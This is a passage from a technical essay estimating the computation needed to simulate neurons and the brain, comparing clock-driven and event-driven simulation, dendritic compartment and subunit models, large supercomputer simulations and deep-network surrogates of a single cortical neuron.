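In the clock-driven formula, N/dt is the number of neuron updates per second and cU is the computation needed for one update. F × N × p is the number of synaptic events per second, and cP is the computation needed to deliver one spike to one synapse. Neurons are therefore updated at every time step, but synapses only when a spike arrives. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) built a large simulator of the cortex that works this way. Carlsmith's estimate has the same form, with cP between 1 and 100 FLOP. If the synapses were also updated at every time step, the second term would be cP × N × p / dt, which is where the figure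 of 1e7 FLOP/s per neuron comes from.

A fully event-driven simulation runs without a clock, keeping a queue of future spikes and jumping from one to the next. Each time a spike arrives, the program uses an amount of computation cU to update the whole receiving neuron and cQ to add or remove entries in the queue. Sandberg and Bostrom do not define cS, but it is presumably the computation needed to work out when the neuron will next fire, which every new input can change. An "event" in this formula therefore takes much more computation than Carlsmith's single addition.

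The time step appears in only one of the three products. Bossard and colleagues point out that a shorter step means more neuron updates but not more spikes, so it doesn't change the synaptic term. For an integrate-and-fire neuron firing at 5 Hz, synaptic compute therefore exceeds the compute for the neuron's own updates above 500 synapses with a 1 ms step, and above 5,000 with a 0.1 ms step.

A neuron with many synapses has few quiet periods, so skipping them saves little work. Sandberg and Bostrom give an example with a firing rate of 1 Hz, 10,000 synapses per neuron and a time step of 0.1 ms. A clock-driven program updates each neuron 10,000 times a second. In an event-driven program, each neuron receives 10,000 spikes a second, an average of one per time step, so it also needs 10,000 updates. The two methods are about equally fast, and the event-driven one could be slower if managing the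 queue takes much work.

The event-driven program needs fewer neuron updates than the clock-driven one when the number of spikes a neuron receives per second (F × p) is below the number of time steps per second (1/dt). With 1,000 synapses at 0.1 Hz, a neuron receives 100 spikes a second, so event-driven updating takes a hundredth as many updates as a 0.1 ms clock. With 10,000 synapses at 1 Hz, it takes ten times as many updates as a 1 ms clock (author's calculations).

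Jumping from spike to spike also depends on the neuron model. For integrate-and-fire models, a program can calculate exactly how the voltage will change until the next spike arrives. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations have no such exact solution, so a program has to work through the interval in small steps. Direct electrical connections between neurons make simulation even more demanding because they transmit voltage continuously, not just at spikes.

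### Why neurons can need as much compute as synapses

There are 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons, so one might expect synapses to account for almost all the compute. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, thought the compute for firing decisions (working out from a neuron's inputs whether it spikes) would be "in the noise" by comparison.

A neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, but a simulated neuron typically needs at least 1,000 updates a second, while each synapse receives only 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. The neuron is therefore updated about 1,000 to 10,000 times as often as each synapse, which roughly cancels the difference in numbers. On Carlsmith's figures, a neuron receives 0.1 to 10 spikes in a 1 ms step (synapses per neuron × firing rate × step length). At 1 FLOP per spike, its synapses need 0.1 to 10 FLOP per millisecond, compared with 13 for the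 neuron itself in the Izhikevich model and 1,200 in Hodgkin-Huxley. At 100 FLOP per spike, the synapses need 10 to 1,000, which is about the same range as the two neuron models (author's calculation).

Carlsmith's range for firing decisions is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, the same as for synapses. The low end assumes a ReLU evaluated every 10 ms, and the high end assumes a Hodgkin-Huxley model, which he thought was probably more than the brain's tasks require. The two ranges match only because he counts synapses per spike and neurons per time step. If both were updated every millisecond, an Izhikevich neuron's synapses would need 77 to 770 times as much compute as the neuron itself, even at 1 FLOP per synapse update (author's calculation).

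### Counting neurons by the spike

Sarpeshkar also seems to count a neuron's compute per spike. As Carlsmith reads the estimate, it allows 1,200 FLOP for each spike and none between spikes. The 1,200 FLOP is Izhikevich's figure for running the Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond. At an average rate of 5 Hz, each neuron needs 6,000 FLOP/s. Running the Hodgkin-Huxley model continuously takes 1.2e6 FLOP/s, or 200 times as much.

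The choice between counting per spike and per time step makes a large difference to the total. Sarpeshkar assumes 2.4e14 synapses, which receive 1.2e15 spikes a second at 5 Hz. At 40 FLOP per spike received, the synapses need 4.8e16 FLOP/s. Firing decisions for 1e11 neurons add 6e14 FLOP/s, about 1% of Sarpeshkar's total of 6e16, which also includes learning. If each neuron needed 1,200 FLOP per millisecond rather than per spike, firing decisions would add 1.2e17 FLOP/s and roughly triple the total (author's calculations).

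Sarpeshkar offered 6e16 as a lower bound, and the low figure for neurons is defensible for that purpose. A program could add up the responses of the synaptic filters, compare the sum with a threshold, and run the Hodgkin-Huxley equations only during the spike. But it would no longer be simulating a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, whose channels keep responding to the voltage between spikes. That response is how the neuron can fire after inhibition ends, for example. An estimate for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons therefore has to include the computation between spikes.

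Christiano suggested that a program could avoid a full update at every step by collecting a neuron's inputs over several time steps and then calculating all the spikes it would have fired in that period. If a 10 ms batch took no more arithmetic than a single 1 ms step, the compute for firing decisions would fall tenfold. Whether such a shortcut exists depends on the neuron model. Feedback also limits the length of a batch, because a spike early in the batch may cause other neurons to send new input back before the batch ends.

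Dividing a neuron model's FLOP/s by its firing rate gives its FLOP per spike. A continuously simulated Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes 1.2e6 FLOP per spike at 1 Hz, 2.4e5 at 5 Hz, and 1,200 only at 1,000 Hz. Crotty, Schult and Segall (2010), in *Josephson junction simulation of neurons*, propose superconducting circuits that behave like neurons and compare their speed with digital simulations. Their table lists Izhikevich's figures of 5, 13, 72 and 1,200 as FLOP per spike, although he gave them per millisecond. This makes little difference when they compare top speeds, because they assume that a mammalian neuron can fire 1,000 times a second. But anyone who combined 1,200 FLOP per spike with an average rate of 1 Hz would get 1.2e14 FLOP/s for a brain of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, which is 1,000 times too low.

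Estimates also depend on whether "per second" refers to the computer's time or the simulated brain's. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 simulation of 22 million neurons on a machine with a nominal capacity of 1.15e13 FLOP/s, which they put at 0.5 million FLOP/s per neuron. But they also report that the machine took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity. At the same efficiency, running the network in real time would have required a capacity of about 3e9 FLOP/s per neuron (author's calculation).

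### A unit error in a fruit fly estimate

Collins (2018) argues in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* that emulating an insect would be a useful step towards emulating a human brain, and estimates the compute needed for a fruit fly. The fly has about 135,000 neurons. With 1,000 synapses per neuron and an average firing rate of 10 Hz, its synapses receive about 1e9 spikes a second, which Collins treats as 1e9 FLOP/s.

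Collins considered this too low because it ignores the computation inside each neuron, and so multiplied it by the 1.2e6 FLOP/s that Izhikevich's figures imply for one Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. The result was 1.2e15 FLOP/s. But 1e9 is already a rate for the whole brain, and multiplying it by a rate per neuron does not give FLOP/s. The second figure should multiply the number of neurons. Rounding to 1e5 neurons, that gives:

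> 1e5 neurons × 1.2e6 FLOP/s per neuron = 1.2e11 FLOP/s

The synapses then add 1e9 FLOP/s, or about 1%. The published figure is 10,000 times higher because it includes the 10,000 spikes each neuron receives per second (author's calculation).

Taken literally, the larger number means that every arriving spike requires 1.2e6 FLOP, enough to simulate a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron for one second. Each neuron receives 10,000 spikes a second, so the program would be simulating 10,000 seconds of activity for every second that passed.

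A fully event-driven simulation doesn't justify it either. At 10,000 spikes a second, a new spike arrives every 0.1 ms on average, and the program only needs to advance the neuron to the next arrival. That takes one Hodgkin-Huxley step of 120 FLOP, and 1e9 × 120 is again 1.2e11. Even simulating a full millisecond per spike, at 1,200 FLOP, would bring the total to only 1.2e12 (author's calculations).

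The mistake weakens Collins's case. Collins concluded that the fastest supercomputers of the time, at 2e17 FLOP/s, could simulate a fly's brain. With the corrected figure, the arithmetic would use about a thousandth of the capacity of the $10,000 graphics processor mentioned earlier. Applied to 1e11 human neurons, the same mistake would produce 1.2e21 FLOP/s instead of 1.2e17. The higher figure is close to the estimate based on the Beniaguev network, so a reader might easily mistake it for independent support of that estimate.

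An estimate of 1.2e15 FLOP/s would be about right for a fly model with 10,000 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron, since 1.2e6 FLOP/s covers only one compartment. Collins did want models with many compartments, but the paper's factor of 10,000 comes from 1,000 synapses firing at 10 Hz, not from a neuron's shape. Doubling the firing rate would therefore double the estimate without changing the number of compartments.

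## Adding dendrites as compartments or subunits

Modellers add dendrites to a point neuron in two main ways. A compartmental model divides the branches into short pieces and calculates a voltage for each piece. A subunit model instead sorts the synapses into groups, adds up the input to each group, and passes each sum through a nonlinear function before combining the results at the cell body. Estimates of the extra compute run from about 11% for ten subunits to a factor of 10,000 for a full set of compartments, although some of that gap comes from different baselines.

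### Cutting up a dendritic tree

A dendrite behaves electrically like a leaky cable. Current that enters at one point flows along the inside of the branch and leaks out through the membrane on the way, so its effect on the voltage fades with distance. In a passive cable, which has no voltage-dependent channels, a steady voltage falls as:

> V(x) = V₀ exp(−x/λ), where λ = √((d/4) × RM/RA)

The length constant λ is the distance over which the voltage falls to about 37% of its starting value. It depends on the branch's diameter (d), the membrane's resistance (RM) and the resistance of the fluid inside (RA). Sandberg and Bostrom give a common guideline of making each compartment a tenth to a twentieth of λ long. The voltage then differs by only 5% to 10% between the two ends, so a single value describes the whole compartment fairly well.

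They put typical length constants at 2 to 5 mm, which would allow compartments of 100 µm or more. In heavily branching neurons, however, they expect the short distances between branch points to require compartments of 10 µm or less. Thin branches also have shorter length constants. With plausible values of RM = 1 Ω·m² and RA = 1 Ω·m, a dendrite 1 µm thick has a length constant of 0.5 mm, and a twentieth of that is 25 µm. A neuron with 10 mm of such branches would need 400 compartments of 25 µm, or 1,000 of 10 µm (author's calculation).

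The voltage in compartment j then follows an equation of this form:

> C dVj/dt = Σ gjk (Vk − Vj) − (ion-channel currents) − (synaptic currents)

This equation adds a sum over neighbouring compartments k to the equation for a point neuron. Each gjk is the conductance of the stretch of branch between compartments j and k, and current flows from the higher voltage to the lower. Each compartment that has voltage-dependent channels has its own gating variables. At every time step, the program updates the gates and synapses, adds up the currents, and solves for the new voltages.

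Forward Euler, the method behind Izhikevich's counts, works badly for that last task. Its longest stable time step shrinks with the square of the compartment length. If the membrane in the example above has a time constant of 10 ms, the limit is about 0.0125 ms for 25 µm compartments and 0.00002 ms for 1 µm compartments. Going from 25 µm to 1 µm would therefore require 25 times as many compartments and 625 times as many steps, or about 16,000 times as much work (author's calculation).

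Simulators usually avoid this with implicit methods, which solve for all the new voltages together and remain stable at longer steps. Because a dendritic tree has no loops, its equations take much less arithmetic to solve than a general set of simultaneous equations of the same size. The program can work inwards from the tips of the branches, eliminating one compartment at a time, and then work back outwards to fill in the voltages. This takes about 8 FLOP per compartment, compared with about 120 for a full set of Hodgkin-Huxley channels (author's calculation).

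Compute therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of compartments, the number of channel variables in each, and the number of steps per second. With the three Hodgkin-Huxley gates in each compartment, a 1,000-compartment neuron needs about 1.2e9 FLOP/s at a step of 0.1 ms. Detailed models often include many more channel types. With fifteen gates per compartment and five times as many currents, the same neuron would need about 6e9 FLOP/s, and cutting the step to 0.025 ms would raise that to 2.4e10 FLOP/s (author's calculations).

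### Is 10,000 compartments a realistic number?

Sandberg and Bostrom's rule is that adding compartments multiplies a point neuron's compute by 1,000 to 10,000. Izhikevich's figure for a Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron is 1.2e6 FLOP/s, so the rule gives 1.2e9 to 1.2e10 FLOP/s per neuron with compartments.

The upper end corresponds to 10,000 compartments, or about one per synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom reason that every synapse has its own dynamics, so the number of variables must grow at least as fast as the number of synapses. They use the synapse count as a rough guide to the number of compartments.

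This is much finer than necessary for calculating voltages. If a neuron has 10 mm of dendrite, 10,000 compartments are 1 µm long each, and the voltage along the thin branch described above changes by only about 0.2% over that distance (author's calculation). Fast signals fade over shorter distances than steady ones, but that would not justify 1 µm compartments. The better reason for treating synapses individually is that an emulation might need to track calcium and signalling molecules inside each one. A program can store those quantities for each synapse without also simulating a full set of ion channels there, so 10,000 may be a reasonable number of synaptic states to store but too many compartments in which to solve the Hodgkin-Huxley equations.

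Working models generally use fewer compartments. *Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex* (2025), for example, describes a model of mouse motor cortex with more than 700 compartments in one type of pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of the cortex. The table multiplies several compartment counts by 1.2e6 FLOP/s (author's calculations).

| Model | Compartments per neuron | FLOP/s per neuron |
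|---|---|---|
| Cortical network by Djurfeldt and colleagues (2006) | 6 | 7.2e6 |
| Pyramidal cell in the mouse motor cortex model | 700 | 8.4e8 |
| Purkinje cell in a cerebellum model by Howell and colleagues (2000) | 4,500 | 5.4e9 |
| One compartment per synapse (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10,000 | 1.2e10 |

The Purkinje cell, a cerebellar neuron with an exceptionally large dendritic tree, comes closest to the 10,000 that Sandberg and Bostrom assume for an average neuron.

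Multiplying any of these figures by 1e11 also assumes that every neuron has a dendritic tree of the same size. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) assigns about 16 billion neurons to the human cortex and 70 billion to the rest of the brain. Most of those 70 billion are cerebellar granule cells, which are tiny and have only a few short dendrites. With 1,000 compartments for each cortical neuron and ten for each of the others, simulating the compartments would take about 2e19 FLOP/s. With 10,000 compartments for each of 1e11 neurons, it would take 1.2e21 FLOP/s, or 60 times as much (author's calculation).

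A neuron model may need fewer than ten compartments if the goal is only to match task performance. Sandberg and Bostrom cite Herz and colleagues' view that reduced models with a few compartments can do most of the computations known to be biologically relevant, except perhaps some nonlinear dendritic processing. Zanichelli and colleagues, citing Carlsmith, say that two to five compartments may be enough in many situations to capture how the dendrites and cell body interact. This would multiply the single-compartment estimate by 2 to 5, giving 2.4e6 to 6e6 FLOP/s per neuron (author's calculation).

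### What large simulations have used

Simulations of whole networks provide a check on these counts, but the published figures must first be converted to the computing capacity needed to run in real time. Djurfeldt's 2006 simulation of 22 million cortical neurons, described earlier, would have needed about 3.1e9 FLOP/s per neuron. Howell's cerebellum model needs the same conversion. Sandberg and Bostrom put it at 0.3 million FLOP/s per neuron, which is below Izhikevich's 1.2 million for a single Hodgkin-Huxley compartment, even though Howell's largest cells had 4,500 compartments.

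The figure is low because the simulation took 2.5 hours to cover 2 seconds of activity, which is 4,500 times slower than life. Running it in real time at the same efficiency would have required (author's calculation):

> Howell: 7.68e10 FLOP/s × 4,500 / 244,016 neurons ≈ 1.4e9 FLOP/s per neuron

Both simulations fall close to the low end of Sandberg and Bostrom's rule, but only by coincidence. Howell's network had 244,000 granule cells and only 16 Purkinje cells, so the average per neuron mostly reflects the granule cells. Sandberg and Bostrom warn in a footnote that each Purkinje cell took much more computation than a granule cell. If each granule cell had one compartment and every compartment took an equal share of the machine's computing power, the real-time figure would be 1.1e9 FLOP/s for a granule cell and 4.9e12 FLOP/s for a Purkinje cell (author's calculation).

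Djurfeldt's neurons had six compartments each, which should need about 7e6 FLOP/s per neuron. Most of the load came from synapses. Each neuron had about 500 of them, with three variables per synapse, and updating those variables every 0.1 ms at 3 FLOP each would add 4.5e7 FLOP/s. The total is about 5e7 FLOP/s per neuron, less than 2% of the 3.1e9 FLOP/s that the machine's capacity implies (author's calculation).

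Simulations of point neurons show a similar gap. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a network of 8 million Izhikevich neurons, with 6,300 synapses each, that ran ten times slower than real time on 4,096 Blue Gene processors. At 2.8e9 FLOP/s per processor, running the network in real time would take 1.4e7 FLOP/s of capacity per neuron. The neuron model needs 1.3e4 FLOP/s, and the synapses would add about 3e4 FLOP/s if each received one spike per second and used 5 FLOP per spike. The arithmetic would then use about 0.3% of that capacity (author's calculation).

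### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The largest detailed simulation so far is of a mouse's entire cortex. In 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues simulated 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on Fugaku. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments. One second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate. Arkhipov said that even much smaller simulations with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

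GeekWire reports Fugaku's capacity as 4.42e17 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 32 and dividing by 9 million neurons gives about 1.6e12 FLOP/s of capacity per neuron in real time, about 500 times the figure for Djurfeldt's simulation and 1,100 times the figure for Howell's. Feng and colleagues report that the Fugaku run performed an estimated 7e15 FLOP/s, less than 2% of capacity. If the program sustained that rate for the 32 seconds, it used the equivalent of about 2.5e10 FLOP/s per neuron in real time (author's calculations).

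Even the lower figure is more than the compartment counts suggest, since hundreds of compartments at 1.2e6 FLOP/s each come to between 1e8 and 1e9 FLOP/s. The difference is more puzzling because the simulator's website, Neulite, describes the neurons as "perisomatic" models. In the Allen Institute's models of this type, only the cell body has voltage-dependent channels and the dendrites are passive, so most compartments should need much less computation than a full set of Hodgkin-Huxley equations. Shorter time steps, additional channel types at the cell body and updates to about 2,900 synapses per neuron could account for some of the gap. The FLOP estimate may also include operations that did no useful work. The 2.5e10 figure is best read as the arithmetic this program used, which may be well above what simulating its neurons required.

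The simulation also left out plasticity and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond), and it had only a simple representation of sensory input. Arkhipov stressed that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not mean the model is complete or accurate.

### Why capacity overstates the arithmetic

A machine's nominal capacity is the rate it could reach if all its arithmetic units were always busy. Brain simulations run far below this rate. Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons, which had no dendrites, and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation sustained 2.4e16 FLOP/s on 18,432 nodes, each with a peak of 1.2e14 FLOP/s, so it used about 1% of the nominal capacity (author's calculation).

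As in the hemisphere model described earlier, fetching synaptic data and passing spikes between processors take up much of the running time. The synapses a spike affects, and the neurons they connect to, are scattered across memory, so the processor often has to wait for their data. Messages between nodes averaged 357 bytes, but the network needs packets of several thousand bytes to run at full speed.

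Memory also determines how large a machine the model needs. The whole-brain version needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory, and these have a combined peak of 5.6e17 FLOP/s (author's calculation). A user has to reserve all of that compute to get enough memory, even if simulating the neurons takes less.

Dividing a supercomputer's peak capacity by the number of neurons simulated can greatly overstate the compute needed per neuron if the simulation used only part of the machine. The motor cortex model with 700-compartment cells took about two hours per simulated second on a supercomputer with a peak of 5.16e15 FLOP/s. Dividing that peak by the model's 10,073 neurons and scaling to real time gives 3.7e15 FLOP/s per neuron, more than the 1e15 that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough for a whole brain. Each run presumably used a small part of the machine, because the researchers ran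 more than 100,000 simulations for the project, which would have taken 23 years if each one covered a second of activity and occupied the whole machine for two hours (author's calculations).

### Detailed and point neurons on the same processor

Simulations from different decades use different hardware and software, so comparing their speeds does not isolate the effect of the neuron model. Cremonesi and Schürmann (2019), in *Telling neuronal apples from oranges*, avoided this problem by predicting how fast three published models would run on the same 18-core Intel server processor. They built a mathematical model of the processor's arithmetic and memory transfers and checked it against measurements of the main parts of each program. Most single-core predictions were within 20% to 30% of the measured time.

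The simplest of the three is a network of integrate-and-fire neurons. The most detailed, from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue, reconstructs each neuron's branches. The intermediate one is a simplified Blue Brain network that replaces each neuron with a point but keeps conductance-based synapses, in which the effect of an input depends on the receiving cell's voltage.

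| Model | Neurons simulated in real time | Processor capacity per neuron, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire point neuron | 39,000 | 3.4e7 |
| Simplified point neuron with conductance-based synapses | 790 | 1.7e9 |
| Detailed neuron | 3.9 | 3.4e11 |

The last column divides the processor's peak of 1.3e12 FLOP/s by the number of neurons (author's calculation). A detailed neuron takes 10,000 times as long to simulate as an integrate-and-fire neuron and about 200 times as long as the simplified one.

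The simplified neuron is the closer match to Sandberg and Bostrom's baseline, so the relevant factor is about 200, well below their 1,000 to 10,000. Even 200 is probably more than the compartments add, because the simplified model also merges each neuron's synapses into 36 groups, which saves computation unrelated to dendrites. For the detailed neuron, Cremonesi and Schürmann chose one of the largest cells in the Blue Brain circuit and switched off an optimisation that avoids some exponentials, and both choices raise the factor.

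These ratios compare running times. The ratios of arithmetic are probably higher, because simulations of simple neurons spend a larger share of their time waiting for memory. Cremonesi and Schürmann also predicted the speeds if all the data were in the processor's fastest cache, where arithmetic becomes the main limit. The integrate-and-fire model would then run 34 times faster, but the detailed model only 2.4 times faster. The detailed model would take about 140,000 times as long as the integrate-and-fire model, up from 10,000, and about 560 times as long as the simplified model, up from 200 (author's calculations). This case is hypothetical, because a detailed neuron is too large for that cache, but it gives a better idea of the difference in arithmetic.

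Large clusters have the opposite effect. As the network and the number of processors grow together, communication delays take up a larger share of the running time for every model, so the detailed network can run less than ten times slower than the integrate-and-fire one. Estimating the FLOP multiplier from running times on such a cluster could therefore give less than 10 for two models that differ by a factor of 10,000 on one processor.

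The type of synapse also matters a lot. Both networks with conductance-based synapses used up the processor's memory bandwidth with only a few cores running, whether or not the neurons had dendrites. In the detailed neuron, calculating synaptic and channel currents took almost 60% of the time when memory was the bottleneck, and updating the channels and synapses took most of the rest. None of the three models includes long-term learning.

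### The tree argument for subunits

Reproducing a dendrite's contribution to the neuron's output may not require simulating its voltages. Carlsmith gives an example suggested by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 FLOP to update. With ten dendritic subunits, it takes 1,120, or 11% more. These totals are consistent with 1 FLOP per input and 10 per nonlinear function.

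| Part of the update | Point neuron | Ten subunits |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nonlinear functions in the subunits | 0 | 100 |
| Adding up the subunits' outputs | 0 | 10 |
| Nonlinear function at the cell body | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,010 | 1,120 |

The increase is small because the neuron has far more inputs than subunits, and regrouping the inputs does not create new ones. Adding more subunits, or several layers of them, raises the total, but the number of inputs limits how much. Each branch point in a tree joins at least two branches, so a tree with 1,000 inputs at its tips can have at most 999 branch points. A 10-FLOP function at each adds about 10,000 FLOP, which brings the neuron to about 11,000 FLOP, roughly 11 times as much as the point neuron.

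The ceiling of 11 depends on how much arithmetic each branch point takes relative to each input. If a branch point takes k FLOP and an input takes 1, the ceiling is approximately 1 + k. If each branch point is a Hodgkin-Huxley compartment at 120 FLOP per step, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,120 FLOP. A tree of 1,000 compartments with the same inputs takes 121,000, so the multiplier is 108 (author's calculation). Sandberg and Bostrom's rule gives 1,000 for the same change because their baseline leaves out the synapses.

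### When inputs count per spike

The tree argument assumes that the program does arithmetic for all 1,000 inputs at every update. Carlsmith points out that the argument fails if the program does arithmetic for synapses only when a spike arrives, but for subunits at every time step. With 100 to 1,000 subunits, the compute for firing decisions could then rise by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

The table shows why, using the same FLOP counts as Amodei's example and a 1 ms time step. In the last column, each of the 1,000 synapses receives one spike per second, so together they receive an average of one spike per millisecond (author's calculations).

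| Subunits | FLOP per ms, all inputs updated | FLOP per ms, one spike arriving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,010 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,120 (1.1 times) | 121 (11 times) |
| 100 | 2,110 (2.1 times) | 1,111 (101 times) |
| 1,000 | 12,010 (12 times) | 11,011 (1,001 times) |

The 12 in the last row is slightly above the ceiling of 11 because it includes the additions that combine the subunits' outputs.

Counting synapses per spike instead of per time step gives much larger multipliers but lower totals. With 1,000 subunits, the neuron needs about 1.1e7 FLOP/s if synapses are counted per spike and 1.2e7 if they are counted per time step. The multiplier is 1,001 per spike and 12 per time step only because the point neuron needs 11 FLOP per millisecond with the first method and 1,010 with the second. Applying the 1,001 multiplier to a total that already counts synapses at every time step would overestimate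 the compute by a factor of more than 80 (author's calculation).

The factor of 1,000 also assumes that the program updates every subunit at every step, including those that have received no spikes. The program could skip most subunits if their output depended only on the spikes arriving at that moment, but a spike's effect usually lasts longer. Suppose it lasts 20 ms, as in Sarpeshkar's synapse model, and the program updates a subunit only during that time. If one spike arrives per millisecond, about 20 subunits are active at once, whether the neuron has 100 or 1,000. At 12 FLOP each, they bring the total to about 250 FLOP per millisecond, 23 times the point neuron's 11 (author's calculation). The saving shrinks as input increases, and at 10 spikes per millisecond the program would have to update most of a neuron's 100 subunits at each step.

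The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, doubted that this kind of argument settles how much compute dendrites need. The count of branch points is reliable, but the 10 FLOP assigned to each one is an assumption, and it must account for everything that makes dendrites hard to model.

### Dendritic spikes

The assumption is weakest when branches produce their own spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues mention local spikes carried by calcium channels and by NMDA receptors, which are synaptic channels that open fully only when the neurotransmitter is present and the local voltage is already raised. Some of these spikes turn into plateaus that keep a branch's voltage raised for tens of milliseconds or longer. During a plateau, the branch's output depends on earlier activity as well as current input. A subunit that reproduces this needs its own variables, which must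 be updated between incoming spikes.

Spikes can also travel from the cell body back into the dendrites, but the tree argument assumes that signals flow only from the tips to the cell body. Including this backward signal adds little compute. If a neuron fires once a second, updating 100 subunits after each spike at 11 FLOP each adds 1,100 FLOP/s to the point neuron's 11,000. The compute rises much more if the returning spike opens channels in the branches that the program must then simulate step by step.

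The compute needed for a neuron with 1,000 subunits depends mostly on the equations inside each one. If each subunit computes a 10-FLOP function every millisecond, the neuron needs about 1.1e7 FLOP/s. Replacing each function with an Izhikevich model, which can produce spikes and whose state depends on recent activity, raises this only to about 1.4e7 FLOP/s. Using Hodgkin-Huxley equations in every subunit raises it to 1.2e9 FLOP/s and turns the subunit model back into a compartmental one (author's calculations).

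## Deep networks that imitate one neuron

Choosing how many subunits to use for a dendrite, and which equations to put in them, involves a lot of guesswork. Another approach is to simulate a neuron in full detail, record its inputs and outputs, and train an artificial neural network to predict the outputs from the inputs. Researchers call the trained network a surrogate and use the compute it needs to run as an estimate of the compute needed to reproduce the neuron's behaviour. The best-known surrogate needs about 2e10 FLOP/s and is the source of the 1e21 FLOP/s brain estimate. Later surrogates of the same cell need over a thousand times less compute.

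### The simulated cell and the network

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) used a deep network to imitate a compartmental model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. The dendrites of such a cell reach through all six layers of the cortex. Hay, Hill and colleagues (2011) presented the compartmental model in *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells*, and used recordings from adult rats to set the density of its ion channels.

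The simulated cell had 639 compartments. Beniaguev and colleagues gave each one an excitatory and an inhibitory input, for a total of 1,278 inputs, and sent random spikes into them. They equate this input with 8,000 excitatory synapses firing at 1 Hz and 2,000 inhibitory synapses firing at 4 Hz, which together deliver 16 spikes per millisecond. The cell fired about once a second.

The surrogate is a temporal convolutional network with seven layers, each containing 128 units called channels. Each channel uses a set of weights, called its filter, to compute a weighted sum over everything in the layer below during the last few dozen milliseconds. Every millisecond, the network outputs a predicted voltage and the probability of a spike.

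The network predicted spikes with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.9911. If you pick one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't, the network gives the first a higher spike probability 99.11% of the time. At the threshold Beniaguev and colleagues used, it still produces about two false alarms per second, compared with one real spike (author's calculation), because 0.2% of silent milliseconds produce a false alarm and there are 999 silent milliseconds for every spike. Some of these false alarms are presumably near misses, since a spike predicted 1 ms late counts as one.

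Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors, whose dependence on the local voltage lets neighbouring synapses influence each other. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units reached an AUC of 0.9769 with the receptors in place and 0.9913 when Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the neuron model. A single dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses was much easier to imitate and needed only four hidden units.

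### Counting the network's arithmetic

Carlsmith counted one multiply-accumulate (MAC) for each weight at each millisecond, assuming that every filter is 35 ms long:

> first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 ms × 128 channels = 5.7 million MAC
>
> six later layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million MAC

The total is 9.2 million MAC per millisecond. At two FLOP per MAC and 1,000 updates a second, that is 1.8e10 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith rounds to 2e10. Multiplying by 1e11 neurons gives 2e21 FLOP/s for the brain. The neuron study's lead author told Carlsmith that the count looked about right.

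Carlsmith's summary table lists 1e21 instead of 2e21, most likely because it counts each MAC as one operation. The table's figure corresponds to 1e7 operations per millisecond, which is the rounded number of MACs. Under the convention of two FLOP per MAC, the figure should be 2e21.

The count also holds only if the program stores each layer's earlier outputs. One output from the last layer depends on 35 outputs from the layer below, which depend on 69 from the next layer down, and so on to 205 from the first layer. A program that recalculated all of them every millisecond would do about 160 times as much arithmetic (author's calculation).

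The filter length of 35 ms is less certain. The preprint gives no lengths for the seven-layer network, but it says the first layer's filters were longer than the others, mainly because this made them easier to display. It also reports that accuracy hardly depended on how the time window was divided among the layers, as long as the total stayed the same. The number of MACs does depend on this division. Extending the window by 1 ms takes 164,000 MAC in the first layer but only about 16,000 in the later ones, because lengthening the filters in all six later layers by 1 ms adds 6 ms to the window.

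With 35 ms filters throughout, the window is 239 ms. The table shows two other ways to cover the same window (author's calculations).

| First filter | Later filters | MAC per ms | FLOP/s per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 40 ms | 4.8 million | 9.5e9 |
| 35 ms | 35 ms | 9.2 million | 1.8e10 |
| 65 ms | 30 ms | 13.6 million | 2.7e10 |

The total can be checked against the network's parameter count, because each weight is used once per millisecond, so the number of weights equals the number of MACs per millisecond. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) cites the version of the study published in *Neuron* in 2021 and gives the network around 10 million parameters. Carlsmith's total of 9.2 million is close to that, so errors in the individual filter lengths probably cancel out or don't matter much.

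The number of neurons affects the estimate more. Running the surrogate for only the 16 billion cortical neurons would take 2.9e20 FLOP/s, about a sixth of the total for 100 billion neurons (author's calculation).

### Skipping the zeros

Nearly all of the first layer's multiplications are by zero, because only 16 of its 1,278 inputs carry a spike in a typical millisecond. A program that handled only the spikes would do about 72,000 additions per millisecond (16 × 35 × 128). The full calculation takes 11.5 million FLOP, 160 times as many operations.

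The six later layers still need 6.9 million FLOP because their inputs are ordinary numbers rather than spikes. The whole network would therefore need about 7.0e9 FLOP/s, a 62% reduction, and a brain of 1e11 such networks would need 7e20 FLOP/s (author's calculations).

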